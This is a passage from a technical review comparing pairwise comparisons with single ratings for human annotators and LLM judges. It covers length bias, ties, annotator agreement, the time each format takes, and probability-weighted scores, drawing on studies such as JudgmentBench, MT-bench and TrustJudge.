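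The comparisons had a different problem, which was answer length. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the longer answer was the higher-level one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have scored 99%, far above the 67% that the lawyers scored by reading the answers.

Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers return for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and regenerated its weaker rival so that the rival was now longer. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these match-ups in the original experiment, but they won only 43.7% after the reversal. To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else:

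$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

The solution is $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance (confidence interval about 44% to 94%).

The estimate that 66% of the advantage was bias holds only if the reversal changed nothing but the effect of length. But a regenerated answer with many more words may also contain more useful analysis. In legal work, answers are often longer because they cover more exceptions.

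With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57% for the excellent answers, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores in the main experiment. The figures come from different sets of pairs, and the follow-up included only comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the comparisons' advantage over rubrics would remain if length were balanced.

Creating quality differences by prompting has other drawbacks. All six dimensions rose and fell together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. The prompts may also have left traces of style that a reader can notice without following the legal argument. Before the experiment, Yang and colleagues checked that GPT-5.4 could tell the levels apart in pairwise comparisons, a test that may favour differences that are easy to see side by side. The advantage of comparisons was 19 points for lawyers with four to seven years of experience but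 only 5 points for those with 20 years or more.

Eight judge models repeated the lawyers' tasks in both formats, and all eight recovered the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubric scores. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer in 89% of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 47% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 60% and 43%. A preference for longer answers would have produced an even higher figure than 89%, so that result doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge than the lawyers.

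GPT-5.4's rubric scores were poor mainly because of the deductions. The model gave higher-level answers slightly more points for good features but deducted more for flaws, perhaps because longer answers offer more to criticize. Its average scores put only 37% of the pairs of levels in the intended order. Without the deductions, this rose to 71%, the same as for its comparisons, so the advantage of comparisons in this model's pooled ranking depended on the deductions. Removing them made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

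A judge can recover the intended order of the three levels without agreeing with the lawyers. GPT-5.4's order had an average correlation with the lawyers' order of 0.38 when both used comparisons and 0.20 when both used rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the lawyers more closely, at 0.61 with comparisons and 0.24 with rubrics. But the lawyers' rubric scores put the levels in an almost random order, so no judge could be expected to match those scores well.

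An older experiment had an expected winner instead of a constructed order. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge BlenderBot, an early chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, against three weaker versions: the same model without a minimum answer length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one with no fine-tuning on dialogue. Workers either compared two chatbots, by single replies or by whole conversations, or judged one chatbot at a time, marking each reply as good or not and then rating the conversation from 1 to 5. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates on the question of which chatbot workers would prefer for a long conversation.

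| BlenderBot against | Comparing replies | Comparing conversations | Marking single replies | Rating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No fine-tuning on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues also had workers compare conversations that each chatbot held with itself, and concluded that none of the five methods was best overall. Comparisons beat single ratings most clearly where the chatbots differed in answer length. They suspect that a difference in length is more obvious when two answers are side by side. They counted a higher win rate for the wordier chatbot as a success only because they expected that chatbot to be better.

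The way Smith and colleagues computed win rates also put the ratings at a disadvantage. They drew ratings of two chatbots at random, so differences in leniency between workers did not cancel out. Ratings still did slightly better for the pair that differed in size, but this is weak evidence because each chatbot received only about 68 conversation ratings.

### Agreement among annotators

Much of the early support for comparisons came from experiments in which the correct order of the texts was not known. In 2010, Belz and Kow reported three pairs of experiments on the fluency and clarity of texts in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*. In each pair, evaluators rated texts on a scale in one experiment and chose the better of two texts in the other. Evaluators were more consistent with themselves and with each other when they chose between texts, and Belz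 and Kow found more statistically significant differences between the systems that produced the texts.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) showed crowdworkers four words or phrases at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. These two answers give the order of five of the six possible pairs. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative. Other workers rated the same 3,207 terms on a nine-point scale, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same total number of annotations for both formats.

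The researchers compared how reproducible the two formats' scores were. They split each format's annotations into random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% of the annotations to reach 0.95. The gap was widest for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When workers rated 180 of the terms a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later, they changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points.

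For the same number of annotations, however, best-worst scaling takes more work, because each annotation requires reading four terms and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure the extra work. Reading four chat model answers is much harder than reading four short terms.

Professional translators gave a less clear result. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had them judge translations from Chinese into English and from English into German in three ways:

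- They marked and classified every error in one translation at a time, and the errors determined its score.
- They marked errors in the same way, but with two translations side by side.
- They only said which of two translations was better or much better, or that the two were about the same.

The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. Song and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure the translators' agreement on which translation was better. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works for more than two annotators.

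| | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement was barely higher when translators simply chose the better translation than when they marked errors in each one separately. It was highest when they marked every error while seeing both translations, which combines the two formats. Seeing both also helped them treat the same error consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side.

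Some of that improvement may be due to practice, because the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024. Consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, for pairs of translations that never appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing translations together sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of experience could have had the same effect.

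Separate marking produced fewer ties than the simple choice, 7% against 19% for Chinese to English, because the errors added up to finely graded scores. Song and colleagues think many of the small differences in score were noise. Averaged over all segments, the three methods favoured the same system in nine of ten pairs. The experiment can't show which method was most accurate because the true order was unknown.

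Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 1-to-5 scale in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, but with only eight people and ten questions per format. The participants rated how well captions fitted their images, compared captioned images with one another, and chose between two captions for the same image. The researchers derived preferences from each person's ratings and left out ties.

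| | Agreement between participants | Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the dataset | Average quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from ratings | 85% | 0.69 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Comparing captioned images | 95% | 0.85 | 98% | 2.6 |
| Comparing captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 95% | 1.2 |

The dataset's scores are averages of other people's ratings on the same five-point scale, so the standard of correctness did not favour comparisons. However, the direct comparisons of captioned images were easier, because the images were 2.6 points apart on average, whereas all possible pairs of the ten rated items were only 1.4 points apart. Comparisons between captions for a single image are a fairer test, since those captions were 1.2 points apart, and participants still agreed more often than in the preferences derived from ratings. With ten questions, though, one different answer changes a participant's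 result by 10 percentage points.

### Why high agreement can reflect a shared bias

Suppose that each annotator independently picks the better of two answers with probability $p$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For $p = 0.67$, the formula gives 56%, close to the 55% agreement that Yang and colleagues found between pairs of lawyers. It also gives 56% for $p = 0.33$. Annotators who are usually wrong agree as often as annotators who are usually right, so we can't tell them apart from the agreement rate alone.

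If the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had always picked the longer answer, they would have agreed with each other every time in both rounds. They would have been right in 99.3% of the original comparisons but in none of the follow-up comparisons, where the longer answer was always the weaker one. Any other visible feature that annotators reward for the wrong reason, such as a confident tone, can produce the same kind of agreement. If the feature stands out more when two answers are side by side, comparisons will raise agreement without making the judgments more accurate.

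The same reasoning applies to the reproducibility of best-worst scaling and to the significant differences that Belz and Kow found. A bias that all annotators share appears in both halves of the data, and it can make a difference between two systems statistically significant.

Low agreement between participants can be harmless if researchers average their ratings. In the image-caption experiment, the average Pearson correlation between two participants' ratings was 0.65, but the mean of all eight participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the dataset's scores.

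### Contradictions between ratings and comparisons

If both formats measured the same quality without noise, a person's comparisons would never contradict the ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them, with ties allowed. Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three workers per item in each format and converted the ratings into derived preferences. The results of the two formats differed for 59% of the pairs:

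| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Direct contradictions thus affected about one pair in seven. Where both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

Much of the rest may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked a fourth worker's comparison against the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point if only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the derived preferences match the comparisons 63.1% of the time, so switching formats caused about as much disagreement as adding another worker within one format. These figures may still understate the effect of the format. A group of three is less noisy than a single worker, so two groups should agree more often than a group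 and an individual.

Different people worked in each format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from differences between the workers. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from workers who saw both answers at once. For 58% of pairs, these ratings implied a different preference than the separate ratings did. Seeing a second answer may have changed what the workers paid attention to, but a second round of separate ratings might have differed almost as much from the first.

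The workers' explanations don't settle the question. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rate denser answers higher but value accuracy more when they compare answers. Yet in one of their detailed examples, the workers who compared the answers preferred the denser one, and the workers who rated the answers marked it down for its density.

Best-worst scaling offers better evidence that the formats can measure slightly different things. For phrases with a negation, Kiritchenko and Mohammad's final scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.74. Scores from random halves of the annotations had a correlation of 0.91 for best-worst scaling and 0.78 for ratings. If the formats differed only by random noise, their final scores should have a correlation of at least $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.78} \approx 0.84$. The lower observed correlation suggests that workers judged these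 phrases somewhat differently when they saw them next to others.

The choice of format can also affect conclusions about chat models. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, which score answers, on feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one using comparisons and the other using ratings. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, the reward model trained on comparisons had a win rate of 45.1%, and the one trained on ratings had 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the one trained on ratings was ahead by 0.7 points, a difference well within chance.

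### Time

Three answers require three judgments in either format, so comparisons took the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* about 40% as long as rubrics. At the same speeds, comparing all 45 pairs of ten answers would take 86 minutes, while scoring the ten answers with rubrics would take 47. Yang and colleagues point out that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on shortcuts such as length.

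The translators' times suggest that the level of detail in the task affected their speed more than the number of translations on the screen. Compared with marking errors in one translation at a time, choosing the better of two took about 60% less time per translation, while marking errors in two side by side took about 20% more.

Comparison does not always save time over a simple rating. In the image-caption experiment, a rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison about 9.5. Without the slowest of the eight participants, all three averages lie between 8.9 and 9.1 seconds. Minni and colleagues argue that reading two captions uses up the time people save on the decision itself. They also cite an experiment on judging art, in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. A painting takes little time to view, but reading two long chat model answers takes about twice as long as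 reading one.

Time per judgment is also a poor measure of total work if one format needs more judgments to reach a conclusion. Smith and colleagues estimated how many hours of work each method needed to show a statistically significant difference between two chatbots. The estimates roughly followed the win rates, so the method that needed the fewest hours depended on how the chatbots differed.

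## Experiments in which one judge model uses both formats

When one model judges the same answers in both formats, and researchers check both sets of verdicts against the same human labels, a difference in agreement cannot come from using different judges or annotators. The eight judge models in *JudgmentBench* did better with comparisons, but they were scored against an intended order rather than human judgement. Comparisons also did better in most studies with human labels, but one from November 2026 found no significant difference overall, and in some of the others the judge made far more comparisons than ratings.

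### Ties in GPT-4's ratings

In the best-known test, from 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and also rate each answer from 1 to 10. On first turns of MT-bench, its comparisons agreed with people six percentage points more often than its ratings did, but this difference disappeared when ties were excluded. Results were similar on second turns and on a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

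GPT-4 and the voter could disagree by picking opposite winners, or by one calling a tie where the other picked a winner. According to the published vote counts, both picked a winner in 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons. They picked opposite winners in 15% of those 859, or 10% of all first-turn comparisons. In another 24% of all first-turn comparisons, only one of them called a tie.

| Votes | GPT-4's format | Agreement | One-sided tie | Opposite winners | Agreement without ties |
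|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first turn | Comparing | 66% | 24% | 10% | 85% |
| | Rating | 60% | 31% | 9% | 85% |
| MT-bench, second turn | Comparing | 66% | 24% | 10% | 85% |
| | Rating | 59% | 31% | 10% | 84% |
| Chatbot Arena | Comparing | 64% | 28% | 8% | 87% |
| | Rating | 60% | 31% | 9% | 85% |

On first turns, the ratings led to the opposite winner from the human annotators' no more often than the comparisons did, so one-sided ties explain the whole six-point gap. On Chatbot Arena, they explain about three points of the four-point gap.

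When only one of the two, GPT-4 or the human, calls a tie, the error is milder than when they pick opposite winners. If such ties count as half right, GPT-4's first-turn agreement with humans is 78% for comparisons and 76% for ratings, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to about 2.5.

Without ties, both formats agreed with human annotators 85% of the time, but on different sets of pairs, because GPT-4 picked a winner more often when it compared answers than when it rated them singly. The extra pairs were probably closer in quality and so harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement without ties rose from about 70% for chat models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. If the comparisons covered a slightly harder set of pairs, they were slightly better than the equal figures suggest.

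*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's disagreement with people depends so much on the gap between the answers that average agreement is an unreliable sign of whether the judge can recover a human ranking. A difference between formats may likewise be large on one set of pairs and absent on another.

More recent judges also give many equal ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) scored judges with a strict measure, which requires the preferred answer to get the higher rating, and a lenient one, which also accepts a tie. The two measures gave very different results because ties were common. Two of the judges gave even the rejected answers average ratings between 7 and 8. When the judges rated an answer ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from the most frequent one. The test used GPT-4's preferences as the standard, so it provides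 evidence about ties and noise but not about agreement with people.

### Ratings that contradict the same judge's comparisons

If ties are the main problem with ratings, a judge's ratings and comparisons should rarely favour opposite answers. GPT-4's rarely did in 2023. In Zheng and colleagues' data, its ratings and comparisons gave different verdicts on 30% of first-turn pairs, but when neither gave a tie, they favoured the same answer 97% of the time. They therefore favoured opposite answers on only about 2% of all first-turn pairs. On Chatbot Arena, they gave different verdicts on 28% of pairs and favoured opposite answers on about 3%.

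In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured such conflicts for other judges on 10,800 pairs of answers. The prompts came from MT-bench and from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 and compared every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts on a pair contradicted each other, the comparison counted as a tie.

| Judge | Pairs with a conflict between formats | Sets of five answers with inconsistent comparisons |
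|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 24.3% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe a conflict as a lower-rated answer that beats a higher-rated one. That would be alarming in a quarter of all pairs, but the definition behind the figures is broader. Let $d$ be the derived preference and $c$ the verdict of the direct comparison, each with the value 1 if the first answer wins, -1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. A conflict is any pair for which

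$$d \neq c.$$

This definition of conflict includes compatible verdicts, such as those on the two Moon answers, which received equal ratings before one of them won the comparison. By this definition, GPT-4's conflict rate on MT-bench in 2023 was 30%, and nearly all of its conflicts involved a tie in only one format. The same may be true of GPT-4o's 28.0%. Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers gave conflicting verdicts about twice as often, though different people worked in each format.

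Wang and colleagues also attribute conflicts to the coarse scale. When they replaced the five-point ratings with probability-weighted scores on a 100-point scale, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Finer scores can't remove every conflict, because some comparisons end in ties, and a tie conflicts with any two unequal scores.

When a judge's ratings conflict with its comparison, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's comparisons matched the human-reviewed labels for 78.7% of pairs. For ratings, they report only how often one scoring method came closer to the reference score than another, so we can't tell from their data which format was more accurate.

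The last column of the table shows a weakness of comparisons. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C, or if it calls A and B a tie and B and C a tie but picks a winner between A and C. Most inconsistencies involved ties. Preferences derived from ratings can't be inconsistent in this way, because any three numbers have a consistent order. This makes them easier to use in a ranking, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

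### One rating against many comparisons

Two papers are usually cited for the claim that judge models agree better with people when they compare texts in pairs than when they rate them one at a time. The first, *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023), tested FlanT5 and Llama 2, two families of small open models, mostly on tasks other than chat. One of its datasets, SummEval, contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 passages, with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

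The models rated each summary from 1 to 10 on one criterion at a time. They also compared every pair of summaries in both orders, choosing whichever label, "Summary A" or "Summary B", they gave the higher probability. Liusie and colleagues then ranked the summaries by the share of comparisons each had won and calculated the Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

Comparisons agreed with human annotators much better than ratings did. The best model at rating, a version of FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.20, depending on the criterion. With comparisons, most models of at least that size reached between 0.30 and 0.50. FlanT5's comparisons also outperformed the much larger ChatGPT's ratings on three of the four criteria.

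However, each summary took part in 30 comparisons, against 15 opponents in two orders, but received only one rating. The model also sampled that rating at random from its probable outputs, which added noise. Averaging 30 verdicts cancels much of the noise, and the share of comparisons won can take 31 values, while a rating can take only ten. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the format from the effects of repetition and a finer scale.

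A better rating method also narrowed the gap between ratings and comparisons. With a more detailed prompt and probability-weighted scores, the correlation for Llama 2 13B's coherence ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.53. Comparisons were still better in most cases. Liusie and colleagues suggest that the ability to rate may emerge only in larger models, since ChatGPT's ratings had correlations between 0.38 and 0.45. They limit their main claim to models of moderate size, but later papers often omit this limit when they repeat the claim.

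The other source, *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), introduced PairS, a search method that ranks texts from a judge model's comparisons without requiring every possible pair, and reported clear improvements over direct scoring. Any method that sorts texts by comparing them still needs several judgements on most texts, so the advantage of PairS over a single rating per text also comes from using more judgements.

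The same problem affects a much more recent test with stronger judges. Xianglong Shi, Shifeng Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction*, used iNews, a dataset of Facebook news posts. British participants had rated their own reactions to the posts from 1 to 7 for arousal (how calm or activated they felt), dominance (how in control they felt) and valence (how negative or positive they felt). The judge saw a screenshot of the post and a profile of the participant and had to predict the reaction.

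GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated each of 4,926 records, where a record is one participant's reaction to one post. They also compared each record with 60 others, half of them other posts for the same person and half other people's reactions to the same post. Xianglong Shi and colleagues turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every record starts with 1,500 points. After a comparison between A and B, A's rating changes according to

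$$r_A \leftarrow r_A + 32\,(y - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the opposite amount. $E$ is the expected result, which follows the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale, so an unexpected win moves the ratings more than an expected one.

They then checked how often each method correctly ordered the two records in every pair with different human ratings. A tie by the judge counted as half right.

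| Judge and format | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, rating | 68.3% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4, comparing | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, rating | 68.5% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% |

Comparisons were up to 4.2 points better than direct scoring, but made no difference for Gemini's predictions of valence. This is a small improvement for 60 comparisons per record. Xianglong Shi and colleagues conclude that direct scoring performs worse than comparison, but they did not test whether repeated ratings would have done as well.

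Ties could account for much of the advantage of comparisons. If GPT-5.4 gave equal ratings to a quarter of the pairs and its comparisons ordered 57% of those correctly, replacing the half credit for ties with the comparison results would add $0.25 \times (0.57 - 0.5)$, or 1.75 percentage points, which is almost exactly the difference for arousal. Comparisons had about the same advantage on pairs whose human ratings were only one point apart, with gains of 1.5, 3.8 and 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4.

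The iNews task also differs from judging chat model answers. The judge has to guess each participant's reaction to a post from a profile, and two participants can have opposite reactions without either being wrong. Higher agreement therefore means better predictions of individual feelings, which may require different abilities than recognizing the better answer to a question.

### The effect of the prompt and the choice of pairs

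*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Kejian Shi, Yixin Liu and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to ordinary chat evaluation. It tested 11 open models as judges on 1,385 pairs of outputs from five datasets with human preferences. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the accuracy of the two rounds. In a separate experiment, the same judges rated each output from 1 to 5. The researchers ran both formats with and without a reference answer by GPT-4o.

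| Dataset | Comparing | Rating | Comparing with a reference | Rating with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.1% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 61.7% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| MT-bench | 74.6% | 68.4% | 76.7% | 73.1% |
| InstruSum | 70.2% | 60.8% | 74.5% | 67.4% |
| HREF | 72.0% | 67.2% | 82.7% | 73.1% |
| Average | 72.3% | 67.8% | 79.1% | 73.6% |

Comparisons agreed with human annotators better than single ratings did, by 4.5 points on average without a reference answer and 5.5 points with one. This is one of the broader tests of the two formats, but it is easy to overlook because the paper is mainly about reference answers and reports the results for ratings in an appendix.

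The treatment of ties also matters here. The human labels mostly exclude ties, so a judge gains nothing by giving two outputs the same score. Kejian Shi and colleagues count the output with the higher rating as the winner, which leaves pairs with equal ratings undecided. If those pairs count as errors, ties in only 9% of pairs would explain the average gap of 4.5 points, because random guessing would get half of them right. Judges that use a five-point scale could easily tie that often.

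Without a reference, the gap between the two formats is largest on InstruSum, a dataset of summaries written to specific instructions. Its 411 pairs are those on which all annotators agreed. This suggests that the better summary was easy to identify, but a summary can be clearly better without being a whole point better on a five-point scale.

In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse output has an attractive but irrelevant quality, such as an engaging tone. The judges were 3.3 points more accurate on this dataset when they rated each output alone than when they compared the two. One possible reason is that the attractive output stands out more beside a plain one. Results from PrePair, a method in which the judge identifies the weaknesses of each output separately before comparing the two, support this idea. PrePair beat ordinary comparison by nearly 10 points on these pairs, reaching 71.5%, but did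 slightly worse on three of the other four datasets.

The wording of the prompt could affect accuracy more than the format did. On LLMBar-Adversarial, comparisons were 61.7% accurate with the standard prompt but only 54.0% with a different one, while ratings were 65.0% accurate. A researcher who tested only the weaker comparison prompt would have found an 11-point advantage for ratings. Adding a reference answer and instructions on how to use it raised the accuracy of comparisons by 13.2 points and that of ratings by 6.7, which put comparisons ahead.

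For stronger judges, the data allow only a rough comparison. GPT-4o was right on 86.9% of pairs when it compared answers without a reference, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together averaged 80.0% when they rated answers individually. On LLMBar-Adversarial, the figures were 84.5% for comparison and 84.0% for rating.

### Counterspeech, where ratings did as well

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, November 2026) reports a different result. Counterspeech means replying to a hateful message to challenge it instead of removing it. Twelve open models with 7 to 141 billion parameters judged human-written replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing. The models rated each reply, usually from 1 to 5, and also compared pairs of replies to the same message, with ties allowed.

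Alali and colleagues had expert ratings of the replies but no expert comparisons, so they turned both the experts' and the judges' ratings into derived preferences. They could then calculate one kappa for each judge's ratings and another for its comparisons, both against the experts' derived preferences on the same pairs.

Across all models, criteria and prompts, the difference between the formats was not statistically significant ($p = 0.073$). The same was true when the replies answered different messages ($p = 0.188$). The averages from the published results suggest that the prompt determined which format came out ahead:

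| Prompt | Mean kappa, comparing | Mean kappa, rating |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the criterion only | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Definition and worked examples | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Definition and a list of evaluation steps | 0.079 | 0.022 |

All of these averages are close to zero, partly because no model could judge suitability. In the rating format, many models also hardly used the scale. Four of the twelve gave every reply a 1 in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, prompt and criterion. In those cases every derived preference was a tie and kappa was 0. Raw percentage agreement would have hidden this failure, because about half of the experts' derived preferences were also ties and a judge that gave every reply the same score would have matched them.

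Models that varied their scores often agreed better with human annotators with ratings than with comparisons. With the shortest prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa for coherence of 0.35 with ratings and 0.25 with comparisons, a difference of 0.107 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.163). For Mixtral 8×7B with worked examples, the figures were 0.34 with ratings and 0.07 with comparisons. But when the prompt listed evaluation steps, Qwen gave every reply the same score for coherence, and its kappa fell to 0 with ratings but was still 0.23 with comparisons.

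On each of the four criteria, the best combination of model and prompt for rating had a higher kappa than the best one for comparing:

| Criterion | Best kappa, comparing | Best kappa, rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Suitability | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Picking the best of 36 combinations after seeing the results makes both formats look better than they are, though a developer who can test several judges against human labels would choose in a similar way. Ratings were riskier in this experiment because they often failed completely, with every answer getting the same score, but that failure is easy to detect without human labels.

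The high share of ties among the labels limits what comparisons could achieve. Suppose a judge never calls a tie but orders every pair correctly where the experts saw a difference. For coherence, it would match about half of the labels, and chance agreement would be about 25%. Its kappa would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.50 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.33.$$

Qwen's ratings exceeded this limit, so they must have matched some of the experts' ties. Ratings tie automatically when two replies get the same score, whereas a judge comparing the replies has to decide that neither is clearly better.

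Comparison also led the judges to agree more with one another than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B agreed most with the experts on average in same-message comparisons, but its mean kappa was 0.11 with them and 0.39 with the other models. For coherence, its kappa was 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the experts. Judges who see two texts together may agree because they respond to the same visible feature, just as the lawyers may have favoured longer answers.

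### Whether the human labels were votes or ratings

The counterspeech labels came from ratings and the MT-bench labels from votes, which may explain the conflicting results. People may judge answers by different qualities when they rate than when they compare, and a judge model might too. Each format would then agree best with human labels collected in that format.

| Judge and material | Human labels | Treatment of ties | Comparing | Rating |
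|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MT-bench, first turn (2023) | Votes | Third verdict | 66% | 60% |
| The same | Votes | Dropped | 85% | 85% |
| 11 open models, chat answers and summaries (February 2026) | Preferences, mostly without ties | Higher rating wins | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| FlanT5 and Llama 2, summaries (2023) | Ratings | Rank correlation | mostly 0.3 to 0.5 | below 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4, reactions to news, arousal (September 2026) | Ratings | Human ties excluded, judge's ties half right | 70.1% | 68.3% |
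| 12 open models, counterspeech (November 2026) | Preferences derived from ratings | Third verdict | mean kappa 0.07 | mean kappa 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, counterspeech, coherence | Preferences derived from ratings | Third verdict | kappa 0.25 | kappa 0.35 |

The idea that a judge agrees better with humans when it uses the same format as they did does not hold in general. FlanT5, Llama 2 and GPT-5.4 all agreed better with human ratings when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. The idea could still be partly right, because these judges made 30 or 60 comparisons for every rating, and the extra judgements may have outweighed any benefit of matching the human format. Where each format used about the same number of judgements, comparisons agreed better with human votes, and neither format agreed clearly better with human ratings. But this last result comes only from the counterspeech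 study, whose texts, judges and prompts also differed from those of the other studies.

The number of ties among the labels explains at least as much. The figures for pairs of annotators imply that people called a tie in about 21% of first-turn votes on MT-bench. The counterspeech experts rated on a short scale and used little of it, giving a 1 or a 2 in 95% of their coherence ratings. As a result, about half of the preferences derived from their ratings were ties.

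A simple model shows how much this can matter when ties count as a third verdict. Let $h$ be the share of pairs that people tie and $t$ the share that the judge ties. Assume that the judge's ties are unrelated to people's and that it picks the right winner 85% of the time when both sides pick one. Their agreement is

$$h\,t + 0.85\,(1-h)(1-t).$$

If people tie 21% of pairs, agreement falls by about 4.6 points for every 10 percentage points of ties the judge adds, but if people tie half of the pairs, it rises by about 0.8 points. A format that produces many ties is therefore at a disadvantage on MT-bench but not on labels like those for counterspeech. Random ties don't raise kappa, but ties that coincide with the experts' do.

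The format of the human labels can affect the result even if people judge the same quality in both formats, because short rating scales create more ties than votes do. To separate this effect from that of the judge's format, researchers would have to collect both human votes and human ratings for the same answers and compare the judge's output in each format with both. None of the five studies did this.

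Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing whether agreement is higher when the judge model and people use the same format. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model did better than the other when people judged in the format it was trained on, but the difference when people gave ratings could easily be due to chance. The experiment also measured how people judged the answers the reward models chose, not how often GPT-3.5 Turbo itself agreed with people.

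## Finer scores from a judge model's probabilities

Ties accounted for most of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and its comparisons, and researchers can remove ties without showing the judge a second answer. Before a judge model writes its score, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a number) that could come next. Ordinary use keeps one token, usually the likeliest, and discards the rest. The weighted score uses the probabilities of all the possible scores:

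$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the score $k$. The denominator corrects for tokens that aren't scores. If a judge puts 0.9 on 4 and 0.1 on the word "The", the numerator alone is 3.6, although 4 was the only score the judge considered.

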